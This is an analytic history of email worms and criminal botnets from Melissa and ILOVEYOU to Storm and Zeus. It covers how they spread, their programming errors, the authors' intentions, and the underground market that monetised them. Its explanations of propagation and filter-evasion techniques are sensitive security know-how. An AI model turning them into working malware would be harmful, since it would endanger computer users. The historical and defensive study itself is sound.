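Melissa's macro lowered Word's security settings so that later macros would run without a warning. It then made Outlook, Microsoft's mail program, send the document to the first 50 entries in every address book it could read. The subject line was "Important Message From" followed by the sender's real name, and the text presented the attachment as a document the recipient had asked for (CERT/CC, 1999). If an entry was a mailing list, everyone on the list received a copy. Melissa also infected the template that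 Word uses for new documents, so it was a virus as well as a mass-mailing worm, and it could mail out a victim's own confidential files.

Melissa sent 50 messages from each victim's computer, so it could spread if slightly more than one recipient in 50 opened the document on a computer with the right software. If one in ten did, each infected computer would infect five others, and after seven rounds one infection would have grown to about 98,000 (1 + 5 + 25 + … + 5^7), as long as no two victims had contacts in common. The real outbreak began with an unknown number of newsgroup readers, so it may have needed fewer rounds.

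The first confirmed reports of Melissa came on Friday 26 March. By Monday it had reached more than 100,000 computers, according to a CERT/CC FAQ (1999). This figure is a minimum, because it covers only organizations that reported to CERT. One site received 32,000 infected messages in 45 minutes. The U.S. Department of Justice's press release *Creator of "Melissa" Computer Virus Pleads Guilty to State and Federal Charges* (1999) put the total at more than one million in North America. Over five days, the virus spread as far as China and Japan (Granito, *Melissa virus creator gets reduced prison sentence*).

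Smith said in court that he had expected only minor damage and thought he had included features to limit it. New Jersey's attorney general, John Farmer, disagreed, saying in CBS News' *Melissa Virus' Author Owns Up* that Smith had wanted "a total disruption of worldwide communication". The code partly supports Smith's account, since Melissa marked each computer it infected and normally sent only one batch of messages from it. But he also designed it to evade antivirus software and later destroyed the computers he had used. Like Morris, he limited what his program did on each machine without allowing for the combined effect. Mail servers had to handle messages from all the infected computers at once, and some organizations took their servers offline.

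### ILOVEYOU

Onel de Guzman was a 23-year-old computing student in Manila who wanted to get online without paying. Philippine providers charged for dial-up access by the minute, and his college had rejected his thesis, which proposed a program to steal other people's Internet passwords. In 2019 the journalist Geoff White found him at a phone repair stall. De Guzman told White, in Computer Weekly's *Revealed*, that he had reworked an earlier password stealer and added a routine that mailed it to a victim's Outlook contacts. He sent the first copy to someone in Singapore and went out drinking. He said he had chosen a subject with wide appeal because "many people want a boyfriend", but had never meant the program to spread worldwide.

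In May 2000, when reporters asked whether he might have released the worm by accident, de Guzman said only that it was possible. His later account is more plausible, because he had added the self-mailing feature. It is less clear how much of the code was his own. Aravilla (2000), in *NBI*, reported that Philippine investigators thought a suspect had modified and renamed a program that somebody else had created. CNN (2020) described the worm as a clumsy combination of several existing malicious programs.

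The message said "kindly check the attached LOVELETTER coming from me". The attachment's name ended in ".TXT.vbs", which marked it as a script, a small program in readable code. Windows hid the last part of a file name by default, so most recipients saw what looked like a text file. Ducklin's *ILOVEYOU* explains that Outlook ran such a script without warning when the user double-clicked it, and that the script could then make Outlook send mail. De Guzman told White that he had used a flaw in Windows 95, but Levy (2000) wrote in *ILOVEYOU worm*, a message sent to a security mailing list on the day of the outbreak, that the worm exploited no new flaws.

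The worm also replaced pictures, scripts and other files with copies of itself. Anyone who later clicked on one of these files ran the worm again, and it could spread to colleagues through shared folders. Its other payload, the password stealer, achieved nothing for de Guzman because the Internet company whose server was collecting the passwords soon took that server offline. The worm continued to spread and destroy files.

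ILOVEYOU appeared in Asia on Thursday 4 May 2000 and spread west as people started work. By 6 p.m. Eastern time that day, CERT had received more than 400 reports covering over 420,000 computers, according to *Critical Infrastructure Protection*, Brock's (2000) testimony to Congress for the General Accounting Office. Four days later, the total was just over 500,000 (CERT/CC, 2000). More than four-fifths of these computers were therefore reported on the first day, although some organizations hit later may not have bothered to report. Most of the 20 federal agencies Brock surveyed had trouble with e-mail for a day or less, but parts of the health department had trouble for six days.

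The agency that runs hospitals for veterans received seven million ILOVEYOU messages in the first week, compared with 750,000 during the whole Melissa episode. Brock attributes ILOVEYOU's faster spread partly to timing, since Melissa came out just before a weekend. ILOVEYOU also mailed itself to everyone in a victim's address books, whereas Melissa stopped at 50 entries in each.

CNN reported more than one million infected computers within five hours, and Computer Weekly wrote that "reportedly" 45 million were infected within a day. Neither identified who counted them. CERT's figure of half a million is certainly too low for the whole world, but 45 million is 90 times as high, and there is no known method for how it was calculated.

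### Copies and kits

Because ILOVEYOU was a readable script, every recipient also received its source code. People began releasing altered versions within hours. One changed little more than the subject line and the attachment's name, to make the message look like a joke. Another thanked the recipient for a purchase. A version with the subject "VIRUS ALERT!!!" overwrote files that Windows needed to run. Two weeks after the outbreak, Brock reported at least 14 versions. A later CERT notice, reprinted by LWN, describes a version called LoveLetter.AS that promised secrets about the US president and the FBI. Antivirus companies usually lettered variants in sequence, so this would have been about the 45th.

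People who made these copies had to understand only the part of the script they were changing. Using a worm kit required even less knowledge. The user supplied details such as the wording of the message, and the kit wrote the worm. Jan de Wit, a 20-year-old Dutchman, used one to make the Anna Kournikova worm. According to CyberGhost VPN's *Anna Kournikova Virus*, he reportedly finished it in a few hours, with a kit by an Argentine programmer who called himself [K]Alamar.

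De Wit released the worm on Sunday 11 February 2001. The attachment was a script disguised as a picture of the tennis player Anna Kournikova, and its file name had the same kind of double ending as the love letter's. It worked nine months after ILOVEYOU made front-page news. *Anna Kournikova (computer virus)*, an encyclopedia article, states that the worm infected millions of computers and that De Wit later said he had wanted to draw attention to security holes, not to do harm.

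The number of reports suggests that the Anna Kournikova worm caused a smaller outbreak than ILOVEYOU. By 7 p.m. Eastern time on Monday, its first working day, more than 100 sites had reported the worm, according to CERT/CC's *CERT Advisory CA-2001-03 VBS/OnTheFly (Anna Kournikova) Malicious Code* (2001). ILOVEYOU had produced four times as many reports at the same stage, averaging about 1,000 computers each. At that average, 100 sites would mean about 100,000 computers. This estimate is rough, and it doesn't show how long the peak lasted. The worm affected only Outlook users who had not installed available security updates, which may help explain why it spread less widely.

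Graham Cluley of the antivirus company Sophos told CNN that ILOVEYOU was no more complex than the thousands of other viruses in circulation. According to Brock, antivirus companies had identified more than 53,000 viruses by May 2000, and most new ones were fairly harmless or easily stopped by existing antivirus software. Writing a worm was easy, but only a handful spread as ILOVEYOU did, and their authors' skill does little to explain why.

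### MyDoom, Netsky and Bagle

MyDoom appeared in January 2004, and nobody has publicly identified its author. Its messages often looked like notices that an e-mail had failed to arrive, with the worm attached as the supposed original. Sophos said in a statement carried by ITWeb that the worm opened a backdoor, a hidden way in that let other people use infected computers to attack websites. This suggests a practical purpose, but it is hard to be sure without knowing who wrote the worm. Sophos ranked MyDoom fifth among the viruses of the first half of 2004.

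Netsky, another mass-mailing worm, followed in February. Its author, Sven Jaschan, was a student who lived with his parents in Waffensen, a village in northern Germany. He was 18 when police raided the house in May. According to the Sophos statement *Virus Writing on the Increase* (2004), he belonged to a group called Skynet that distributed the worm.

Netsky's writers were competing with Bagle's, who had also made a mass-mailing worm. Sophos described the two sides as trying to outdo each other in public, and six of the biggest viruses of the half-year were versions of Netsky or Bagle. The two sides also left insults for each other in their code. Some versions of Netsky removed Bagle and MyDoom from the computers they infected, which then sent out Netsky instead.

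The rivalry gave both sides a reason to keep releasing new versions. Netsky alone had more than 30 by the end of the year, according to Network Computing's *Netsky*. A Sophos spokesman told TechNewsWorld that the company sometimes had to update its software two or three times a day.

### Sasser and the 70% claim

Jaschan's other worm, Sasser, appeared around the start of May 2004. It entered through a flaw in Windows, so a vulnerable computer could catch it just by being connected to the Internet, without anyone opening a message. Mail & Guardian's *Sasser boy wonder was helping mum* (2004) put the number of affected users at 18 million without saying who had counted them. It also relayed reports that he may have been trying to help his mother and had not intended to cause misery. That motive is hard to reconcile with months of Netsky releases, which the contest with Bagle explains more simply.

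In the summer of 2004, newspapers reported that Jaschan was responsible for 70% of the world's viruses. The figure came from Sophos's review of the first half of the year, and others changed its meaning when they repeated it. DW's *Germany's World Class Computer Worms* (2004) attributed to him 70% of all worms that had "traveled through cyberspace". Computing's *Virus writer responsible for most viruses in first half of 2004* attributed to him 70% of all viruses "affecting businesses and homes". Sophos recorded 4,677 new programs in those six months, so the figure cannot be a share of the different programs in circulation.

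Sophos's monthly virus charts counted reports. Help Net Security's *Top Ten Viruses And Hoaxes Reported To Sophos In June 2004* (2004) describes the charts as based on viruses spotted by the company's network of monitoring stations. The table compares the June chart with Sophos's count for the whole year.

| Worm | Share of reports, June 2004 | Share of reports, 2004 |
|---|---|---|
| Netsky (versions in the top ten) | 18.0% | 41.6% |
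| Sasser | 6.8% | 14.2% |
| Zafi-B | 30.4% | 18.8% |
| Bagle-AA | 1.2% | 1.6% |
| MyDoom-A | not in the top ten | 2.4% |

Sophos attributed more than 55% of the full year's reports to Jaschan. The Netsky and Sasser rows add up to 55.8%, so the company seems to have credited him with every version of Netsky in its top ten. It is uncertain whether he wrote them all, because he belonged to a group, and Network Computing wrote only that he faced trial for allegedly creating the original Netsky.

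His share also varied by month. In June, after his arrest, the same worms made up about a quarter of reports, and Zafi-B, a Hungarian worm first seen on 11 June, overtook them all. His worms kept circulating, though, and a version of Netsky from March was the most reported virus of the year.

Reports of a worm are a poor guide to how many computers it infected. One computer with Netsky could send many messages, each of which might reach a monitoring station, while Sasser sent no e-mail. A chart based on reports could therefore exaggerate Netsky's share of infections and understate Sasser's. The evidence suggests that worms linked to Jaschan produced most of what Sophos detected in early 2004, but it is unknown whether most infected computers had one of his worms.

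### The conditions the worms shared

Office computers were far more uniform than the Internet as a whole. Some experts told eWeek in 2001 that the Internet ran on too many different systems for a single worm to reach much of it. But Windows had more than 95% of the personal computer market in 2000, according to CNN, and Outlook came with the Office software that most businesses used. An infected computer's address book was therefore full of people whose computers could run the worm and pass it on.

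Seven of the 20 federal agencies in Brock's survey escaped widespread infection by ILOVEYOU, largely because they used mail software other than Outlook. Their staff could still receive the infected message, but a computer without Outlook did not mail it to everyone in the address book. Similarly, Melissa could infect Word documents on a Macintosh but could not send mail from one.

Microsoft had designed its software to run macros and scripts because businesses used them to automate routine work. Macro viruses for Word had existed since 1995, and by 1998 there were more than 1,000 versions for Word and other programs. Administrators could turn macros and scripts off, but CERT warned that this might disable functions users wanted. Most organizations left them on, and nothing on the screen made clear that opening a letter could run a program.

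People were also less suspicious of a message from someone they knew. Worms that read address books mailed themselves to the victim's contacts, so they arrived from a familiar sender. CERT advised people not to run code that arrived by e-mail, whoever had sent it, unless they knew where the code came from. At the Justice and Commerce departments and one Treasury bureau, many copies of ILOVEYOU arrived but few people opened them, because staff were used to distrusting unexpected messages. At the US Army's Forces Command, by contrast, the worm got onto a mailing list with 50,000 subscribers.

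Antivirus software offered little protection in the first hours. Scanners recognized a virus by its signature, a pattern taken from a known sample, so they usually missed a new worm until the manufacturer had analyzed it and customers had installed the update. On 4 May the Department of Agriculture could not get the update until after 1 p.m., partly because customers worldwide were trying to download it at once. Some parts of the Treasury had to distribute it by hand.

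Each altered version could restart the delay. Many agencies blocked messages with "ILOVEYOU" in the subject line, but this didn't stop the version that posed as a joke. Some of these filters also blocked official warnings that named the worm. After a supplier warned it at 7:46 a.m., the Federal Emergency Management Agency had more success with a cruder method, limiting the size of what could pass through its firewalls until its scanners were up to date.

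## How much did programming errors decide?

A programming error held the first version of Code Red back for a week, but similar errors did not slow Slammer. When a program spread much further than its author wanted, the code had often worked as written, but the author had misjudged what thousands of copies would do together, as Morris did with his one-in-seven rule.

### Programs that spread further than intended

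The small test worm at Xerox crashed about 100 machines overnight, and Shoch and Hupp could only guess why. They better understood another way their worms grew too large, which required no faulty code. Suppose a worm is instructed to run on two computers at opposite ends of a cable, and someone disconnects the device that joins the two halves. Each copy stops receiving messages from the other, treats it as failed, and starts a replacement on another machine. When the connection returns, the network has two worms on four machines instead of one worm on two.

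Shoch and Hupp made the worms more stable by having the copies exchange more information. A copy shut itself down if it repeatedly failed to receive information from the others, on the assumption that it was the cause. A separate program, the "worm watcher", monitored the network and could shrink or stop any worm that outgrew its limit. After the first tests the worms ran without trouble, some for weeks and one for more than a month.

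In December 1987 a program called Christmas Tree reached IBM mainframes by e-mail as a Christmas card. When a recipient ran it, it mailed itself onward, as Melissa did more than eleven years later. It brought down IBM's worldwide internal network and BITNET, which linked universities. Capek, Chess and colleagues (2003) call its effect inside IBM surprising. The greeting suggests that the author wanted to amuse people and did not foresee an outage, but this is inferred from the program, not taken from the author's own account.

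Samy Kamkar left a clearer record of what he expected. In October 2005 he was a 19-year-old in Los Angeles who wanted to look popular on MySpace, a social network with 32 million members. He put code in his profile that ran whenever another member viewed the page. The code added Samy to the viewer's list of friends, wrote "... and Samy is my hero" at the bottom of the viewer's profile, and copied itself into that profile, where it would run for the next visitor.

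He released it just after midnight on 4 October. In an interview quoted in Computerworld New Zealand's *Teen uses worm to boost popularity* (2005), he said anyone could have predicted exponential growth, but "I just had no idea it would proliferate so quickly". After eight hours he had 200 friend requests, which surprised him. After thirteen he had about 8,900 friends and requests combined. The count then passed 200,000 and, later the same day, one million.

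Starting from one profile, the worm reached 200 after eight hours and 8,900 after thirteen. Both figures imply that it doubled about every hour, so it had not sped up. At that rate it would take 20 hours to reach a million, which fits his account. Few profiles would have been infected in the first third of that time.

### Errors in Code Red, Slammer and Blaster

The first version of Code Red appeared on 12 July 2001. It chose targets with a random-number generator, which turns a starting value, called the seed, into a series of numbers that look random. The same seed always gives the same series. As CAIDA explains, the worm's seed never changed, so every infected machine tried the same addresses in the same order.

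If all infected machines work equally fast, the first one is always furthest down the list. Every later copy starts at the top, among machines that already have the worm or are immune to it. Only the first machine finds new victims, so infections rise at a steady rate instead of doubling as the epidemic model predicts. In practice, a fast machine could overtake a slow one, but most attempts to infect machines were still wasted.

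The error also made the worm easy to recognize. Each newly infected machine tried the same 23 addresses in the San Diego telescope within its first fifteen minutes. Moore and colleagues identified the three machines that started the outbreak because their addresses were not on any of the worm's lists, so no other copy could have infected them.

The second version, which spread so fast a week later, used the same security hole and payload and differed only in that each copy had its own seed. The comparison is about as close to a controlled experiment as the history of worms offers, and it shows that one small error can decide how far a worm spreads, but only until somebody corrects it.

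Slammer's author made comparable mistakes, but they mattered far less. In *Inside the Slammer Worm*, Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) found a wrong constant in the random-number routine and a leftover value that the author had failed to clear. As a result, each copy cycled through a list of addresses that covered only part of the Internet. But each copy seeded the routine with the number of milliseconds since its computer had started, so different copies used different lists, which together covered every address.

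The researchers wrote in their announcement, carried by the network operators' mailing list NANOG (2003), that Slammer's bugs "did not slow the spread of the worm". The bugs did hamper the researchers, who would have had to monitor addresses on every one of the worm's address lists to identify all the infected machines. If Slammer had used a fixed seed, as Code Red did, the same bugs would have kept it out of large parts of the Internet.

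Blaster began spreading among Windows computers on 11 August 2003. Its best-known error was in the payload, which was designed to make infected computers flood windowsupdate.com with traffic from 16 August, perhaps to stop people from downloading patches. eWeek's *Blasters Near Miss and an Apology From Microsoft* explained that this address only redirected visitors to Microsoft's real update site. Microsoft removed the name from the Internet's directory of addresses on 15 August, so the traffic had nowhere to go. "Microsoft has pulled the Blaster's teeth," an executive at the monitoring company Keynote Systems said in Route Fifty's *Microsoft tries to shut out MSBlaster* (2003). Symantec reported no noticeable impact from the attack, and people could still download updates from the real site.

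Code Red's author had already made a similar mistake. The first version's attack on a White House web address failed because the site moved to a different numerical address, according to the University of Texas at Austin's *Anatomy of an Attack*.

Blaster's wrong target did not limit its spread. In *The Blaster Worm*, Bailey, Cooke and colleagues (2005) estimated that it infected at least 100,000 Windows systems. Symantec counted over 572,000 infected addresses soon after the planned attack, although some computers will have appeared under several addresses. Bailey and colleagues also noticed that the attack code kept resetting its random-number generator without drawing a number from it, and concluded that the worm's author had a poor understanding of such generators. Yet F-Secure (2004) ranked Blaster among the three largest Internet worm outbreaks up to then, with Slammer and Sasser.

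### Welchia, the worm that made repairs

Welchia appeared a few days after Blaster. It removed Blaster from the machines it reached and patched them, so its author apparently meant to help. It also flooded networks with traffic.

The epidemic model shows why a repair worm is likely to do this. Suppose that it scans as fast as the hostile worm, enters through the same hole, and closes the hole behind it. As before, let i be the share of the vulnerable population with the hostile worm and u the share that neither worm has reached, and let w be the share running the repair worm. Copies of the repair worm find each hostile infection at the rate K × w, so

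di/dt = K·i·(u − w)

The hostile worm starts to decline once w is larger than u. The repair worm gains both the untouched machines and the ones it takes over:

dw/dt = K·w·(u + i)

Adding the two equations shows that i + w, the share of machines that are scanning, grows at the rate K·u·(i + w), just as it would with a single unopposed worm. The repair worm replaces the other worm on infected machines, but total scanning rises just as quickly and stays high until the repair worm stops itself or people remove it.

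In this model the hostile worm eventually dies out, but Bailey and colleagues found Blaster "still very much alive" a year later, despite the antiworm and a widely downloaded removal tool from Microsoft. Part of the explanation may be that the model leaves out computers that were switched off or shielded at the time and came online unpatched later.

### Why authors could not foresee the result

No author had a realistic network to test on. Morris could test whether an attack worked, but not how often copies would return to the same machine. Someone who tried the first Code Red on two computers could have watched one infect the other without noticing the fixed seed, which shows up only when the targets of several copies are compared. Even Shoch and Hupp discovered the worst fault in their worm on the network their colleagues used for work.

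A calculation in advance would not have helped much, because a small error in the growth rate produces an enormous error in the total. MySpace had 9.5 billion page views in September 2005, or about ten per member per day. If every view had been a member looking at a profile, an infected profile would have infected another roughly every 2.4 hours. The doubling time would then have been 0.69 × 2.4 hours, or about 100 minutes. That is within a factor of two of the real figure, which is good for such a rough method. The table shows how that error would have affected a forecast starting from one profile.

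| Doubling time | Profiles infected after 20 hours |
|---|---|
| 60 minutes (observed) | 1,050,000 |
| 75 minutes | 65,500 |
| 100 minutes (estimate from page views) | 4,100 |
| 150 minutes | 260 |

A careful author working from public figures would have expected about 4,100 infected profiles, less than half a percent of the real number.

Copies also affect one another and nearby equipment in ways that running a single copy does not reveal. At the end of one Xerox experiment, up to 120 machines had to reload their normal program from the same server. The server could not handle them all at once, so Shoch and Hupp made each machine wait a random interval first. A single copy of Slammer could usually send more than its site's outgoing connection could carry, which cut off the uninfected computers there as well. The second version of Code Red could not infect routers, modems and printers, but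 it crashed or restarted some that had web interfaces, and its author could hardly have tested it on every model.

Authors usually could not recall a program once they had released it. The stop signal worked at Xerox because every copy was on a network its authors could reach and was programmed to stop when it received the signal. Morris could only ask a friend to post a warning. Samy remembered that when his total passed 200,000, he didn't know what to do except enjoy his remaining freedom. Even Code Red's built-in stopping date failed on machines with wrong clocks.

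A stop signal would have made a worm safer to release, but defenders could have used it too, so an author who wanted the worm to survive had a reason to leave it out. Morris weakened his worm's check for existing copies because he feared defenders would exploit it.

### The releases that nobody recorded

The known cases suggest that an author's intentions are a poor guide to how far a program spreads. Samy's worm, written as a joke, reached a million profiles. The two versions of Code Red carried the same payload, but only one spread quickly. These cases can't show how often a program stayed small when its author expected it to, because a program that infects three machines and dies out rarely leaves a record.

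Known cases can greatly overstate how often releases go wrong, because outbreaks are more likely to be recorded than quiet releases. Suppose 1,000 people release programs they expect to spread only a little, and ten of the programs cause outbreaks. If every outbreak becomes known but only one in 100 of the quiet releases does, the record will contain ten outbreaks and about ten quiet releases. Half of the known releases will have gone wrong, although the true rate is 1%. A list of unintended actions by AI agents would have the same bias if it left out the uneventful runs.

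A few small cases were recorded. Creeper and the later Xerox worms stayed contained, but their programmers had permission and could watch the machines. Moore and colleagues list three worms with limited spread between the Morris worm and Code Red: WANK, an anti-nuclear protest worm of 1989, and Ramen and Lion, both from early 2001. Even these spread far enough for someone to analyse and name them.

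Worms whose errors stopped them on the first machine are missing from the record. Slammer and Blaster caused two of the largest outbreaks of their time, so they aren't typical of worms with bugs. Programming errors may have prevented many more outbreaks than bad forecasts caused, but nobody has counted the worms that failed.

The programmers' accounts also vary in reliability. Smith had an interest in telling a court that he had expected little damage from Melissa. Samy's account is more believable because it is less flattering. He admitted releasing his worm even though he knew it would spread exponentially.

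## Why did criminal botnets replace hobbyist worms?

Between about 2003 and 2010, people increasingly wrote self-propagating software to earn money. Operators could use infected computers to send spam, attack websites or steal the owners' bank passwords, so they wanted those computers to keep running. This gave them a reason to avoid conspicuous outbreaks like ILOVEYOU, although some botnets were very large and did serious damage. There is good evidence that profit changed the software, but it is less clear why hobbyists faded away, because safer software, arrests and paid security work all arrived in the same years.

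### From worms to rented machines

Agobot, which appeared in 2002, spread like a worm and let its operator control infected machines through Internet Relay Chat, a public messaging system. Each machine joined a chat channel, where the operator could type one command that every machine in the channel would carry out. The source code circulated widely, and other people made many variants.

Sobig, a mass-mailing worm from 2003, had a more obvious commercial use. It installed software that let strangers relay e-mail through the infected computer, which is mainly useful to spammers. Most versions stopped spreading on a set date, and a new version usually followed. Nobody has publicly identified the author, so the motive is an inference from the code.

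Once mail servers began to reject messages from blacklisted addresses, spammers needed infected home and office computers with clean addresses to relay their mail. Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008) argue in *Spamalytics* that this need led to modern large-scale botnets.

Jeanson James Ancheta, a young man from Downey, California, earned money by installing adware, software that shows advertisements, on infected computers. He also rented the computers to people who used them to send spam and attack websites, according to SC Media's *Botmaster Ancheta gets 57 months in jail*. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Computer Virus Broker Arrested for Selling Armies of Infected Computers to Hackers* (2005) called his indictment the first of its kind in the country.

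One botnet operator at one time controlled more than 400,000 computers and made tens of thousands of dollars (IT World Canada's *Botmaster gets 5 years in prison*). If he made less than $100,000, he earned less than 25 cents per machine on average. An operator who earned so little per machine needed a great many machines or a better way to make money from them.

Two botnets that appeared in 2007, Storm and Zeus, show how the business developed. Storm sent spam on a huge scale. Its infected machines found one another through a peer-to-peer network, in which each machine keeps a list of others, so there was no chat channel for defenders to close. Zeus recorded what people typed into their banks' websites. Its author sold it as a kit, so buyers could build their own botnets. Its users spread it by spam and infected web pages, and it generally did not copy itself from machine to machine.

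### An underground market

The business had three steps: infecting machines, using them or renting them out, and turning the result into money. One person could do all three, but by the mid-2000s each step had its own specialists, who met in public chat channels.

*An Inquiry into the Nature and Causes of the Wealth of Internet Miscreants* (Franklin, Paxson and colleagues, 2007) studies one such market, using more than 13 million messages collected from over 100,000 nicknames between January and August 2006. People advertised hacked computers, lists of e-mail addresses, fake bank pages, stolen card numbers and logins for bank accounts. Someone who wanted to steal bank passwords could buy everything they needed without writing any software.

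Criminals still had to turn stolen passwords into cash. A "cashier" emptied the accounts, usually for a fee. Sellers accepted payment through Western Union or E-Gold, an online currency. Western Union sometimes asked the sender to answer questions, so a "confirmer" pretended to be the account's owner. Confirmers often advertised whether they were male or female.

Botnet operators could also extort money by threatening to attack a website, or commit fraud themselves with the infected machines. The rental trade lasted well beyond these years. In 2012 a court sentenced a Phoenix man for selling access to thousands of infected computers, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Arizona Man Sentenced to 30 Months in Prison for Selling Access to Botnets*.

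Traders in the market also robbed one another. Channel administrators marked sellers as trustworthy once they had given away enough working samples. But the administrators also ran an automated service that claimed to look up the credit limit of any card. Franklin and colleagues read the code of one such service and found that it made up the answer from the card number. Users had submitted 25,696 different card numbers, and the researchers suspected that the administrators were using the service to collect them.

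The study's estimate of stolen wealth is uncertain. It counted 87,143 card numbers that passed a standard check for typing errors and multiplied them by $427.50, the median loss in reported card fraud, to get $37 million. Adding the posted account balances brought the total to $93 million. The calculation assumes that every card worked, that every balance was real and that thieves took all of it. It also includes $16 million of mortgage balances, which would normally be debts. Leaving these out reduces the total to about $77 million. The true figure could also be higher, because sellers kept most of their goods out of public view. Schneier (2007), in *Understanding the Black Market in Internet Crime*, praised the study but called its data "extremely noisy".

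### What 350 million messages sold

Kanich and colleagues measured the income from spam directly by infiltrating the Storm botnet. Storm's operators sent orders from a few master servers to infected machines called proxies, which passed them to other infected machines, called workers, that sent the spam. The researchers deliberately infected eight machines, which became proxies. In the orders passing through these machines, they replaced the spam's links with links to harmless copies of Storm's websites.

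The workers would have sent the same messages anyway, so the study created no additional spam. One copied site was an online pharmacy. A visitor could fill a shopping cart, but clicking "Checkout" produced an error message, and the researchers counted each such click as a sale. The other site offered software for viewing an electronic postcard. Storm used the original site to recruit new machines, but the copy gave visitors a harmless program that only reported that someone had run it.

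| Stage | Pharmacy spam | Postcard spam |
|---|---|---|
| Messages assigned to workers | 347.6 million | 83.7 million |
| Messages accepted by a mail server (estimate) | 82.7 million | 21.1 million |
| Visits to the website | 10,522 | 3,827 |
| Attempted purchases, or programs run | 28 | 316 |

The pharmacy made one sale for every 12.4 million messages. Its 28 customers would have paid a total of $2,731.88 over 26 days. The researchers estimated that their proxies handled about 1.5% of Storm's workers, so the whole botnet would have sold about $7,000 worth of drugs a day, or $9,500 on days when the campaign was running. The higher rate comes to about $3.5 million a year.

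This estimate is far below the "millions and millions of dollars every day" that an IBM employee had claimed for Storm's spam. But it covers only one of Storm's campaigns and is based on 28 people who might not have completed their purchases. Kanich and colleagues warned against applying their rates to other spam.

Storm's operators probably used their own botnet to advertise the pharmacy for their own profit, rather than selling the campaign to an outside customer. The researchers suspected this because a customer would have lost a great deal of money. Spammers who advertised for a pharmacy typically kept up to half of the sale price, which here would be about $4 per million messages, but a commercial spammer charged almost $80 to send that many. The address lists also support this conclusion, because the pharmacy campaign and the recruiting campaigns drew on the same addresses, some of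 them taken from infected computers.

### Three banks

Levchenko, Pitsillidis and several of the same researchers then studied how spam made money. For *Click Trajectories* (2011), they analyzed nearly a billion web links from spam sent between August and October 2010, looking for sites that sold drugs, imitation luxury goods and pirated software. Most of these sites belonged to affiliate programs, businesses that ran the shops and paid spammers a commission of 30–50% on each sale.

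One order for Viagra involved many parties. The Grum botnet sent an advertisement linking to a website hosted in Brazil, and a server in China matched the site's name to its internet address. The payment page was in Turkey, and the customer's money went to a bank in Azerbaijan. The pills arrived from Chennai, India, ten days later.

The researchers attempted 120 purchases, and card networks authorized 76 of them. Only 13 banks received the money. When the researchers weighted the programs by how much spam advertised them, three of these banks handled payments for more than 95% of the goods. One of the three, in Azerbaijan, handled more than 60%.

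Banks were also harder to replace than other parts of the business. A new web address could cost less than a dollar, and a seller could rent a server for $30 a month, but opening an account to accept card payments took days or weeks, and few banks would knowingly accept such customers. The researchers bought from only some of the sites and assumed that every site in a program used the same bank, which their repeat purchases almost always supported. The concentration could also change, as many programs, though not all, moved to other banks over the next four months.

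These findings help explain why botnets became a business that an individual could enter. Someone who controlled infected machines did not have to arrange card payments, pills or customer service, because the affiliate program provided them.

### How profit changed the software

A hobbyist's worm could succeed by reaching many machines for one day. A botnet earned money only while its machines stayed infected, online and obedient. Suppose an operator recruits b machines a day and the removal rate is r per day. The botnet stops growing when removals equal recruits, at a size of

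n = b / r.

A botnet that recruits 5,000 machines a day and keeps each one for an average of ten days levels off at 50,000 machines. If infections last 30 days, it levels off at 150,000. Doubling the length of an infection therefore increases the botnet's size as much as doubling recruitment does, and it attracts less attention.

Kanich and colleagues estimated that the Storm botnet's recruiting campaigns could add between 3,500 and 8,500 machines a day, as many as Code Red infected in two to four minutes at its peak. Storm's operators used infected machines to send spam and left the owners' files alone, since a computer that no longer started would be useless to them. They also varied the text of each message to get past spam filters, and every day they changed the codes that infected machines used to find the botnet's proxies.

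Even if the owners of infected computers noticed nothing, the botnet was much more visible to everyone else. Of the workers that reported back on their deliveries, 81% appeared on a major blacklist at some point. Those not yet listed when they received their orders typically appeared on it within an hour and a half. Their addresses soon became less useful for spam, which gave the botnet's operators another reason to keep recruiting new machines.

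Many botnet operators could also send new software to machines they already controlled, which let them correct programming errors after release. Errors like the fixed seed in the first Code Red therefore protected the public less than before.

### Restraint and persistence

The profit motive made some kinds of disaster less likely. An operator who wiped 100,000 computers would lose his income from them, and one who overloaded the network would have trouble reaching the machines he controlled. A very large outbreak would also draw the attention of police and software companies. Operators therefore had stronger reasons for restraint than Morris or Smith did, because these reasons didn't depend on good intentions or on foreseeing every effect of the code.

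But botnet operators avoided only the behavior that hurt their business. Storm's operators programmed their system to watch for visitors who looked like investigators. It then sent more than a gigabit of attack traffic per second to a machine used by the Spamalytics researchers, Savage recalled in ;login:'s *Interview with Stefan Savage* (2011). A customer who rented a botnet for an afternoon had even less reason to be careful, since someone else had invested in the infected machines.

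Some operators failed to keep their botnets quiet. In February 2005 a chat-controlled botnet run by Christopher Maxwell, a young Californian, damaged computers at a Seattle hospital. It also damaged hundreds of Defense Department computers, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *California Man Sentenced for "Botnet" Attack That Impacted Millions* (2006).

Profit also gave botnet operators a reason to repair their networks after every setback, whereas hobbyists usually lost interest or got caught. Kanich and colleagues guessed that maintaining Storm cost about as much as the wages of two or three good programmers. They estimated its yearly income at $1.75 million after the pharmacy took its half, which would have covered those wages several times over. The shift to profit probably meant fewer sudden outbreaks, more continuous harm, and a lasting supply of infected machines that somebody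 could use for a more destructive purpose.

### Other reasons for the decline of hobbyist worms

Franklin and colleagues describe a shift from "hacking for fun" to "hacking for profit", but they treat it as a common observation, and their seven months of chat data from 2006 cannot show a change from earlier years. Profit could have made botnets more common without causing hobbyists to stop releasing worms.

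Safer software probably explains part of the hobbyists' decline. In August 2004 Microsoft released an update to Windows XP that turned on a firewall by default, which blocked the kind of uninvited connection Blaster and Sasser had used. Mail programs and spam filters also got better at stopping dangerous attachments. These changes should have hindered criminals too, but they were better able to adapt.

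Botnets could survive at response rates too low to sustain a hobbyist email worm. The Storm botnet's postcard campaign gained one machine for about every 265,000 messages. At that rate Melissa, which sent 50 messages from each computer, would have died out at once. A botnet operator could order each infected machine to keep emailing strangers until it had recruited a replacement. A worm like Melissa would have done better than one in 265,000, because its messages came from people the recipients knew. But filters and warier users could still push it below the one in 50 it needed to keep spreading, without stopping a botnet.

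Fear of prison is harder to assess. Police raided Sven Jaschan's home in May 2004, and hobbyist outbreaks became rarer soon after. But prosecutors pursued botnet operators too. The FBI's *'Bot Roast II' Nets 8 Individuals* (2007) listed eight people charged, convicted or sentenced since that June. If the risk of arrest had been decisive, it should have reduced both hobbyist worms and botnets. It may still have deterred hobbyists more, because they earned no money for taking the risk.

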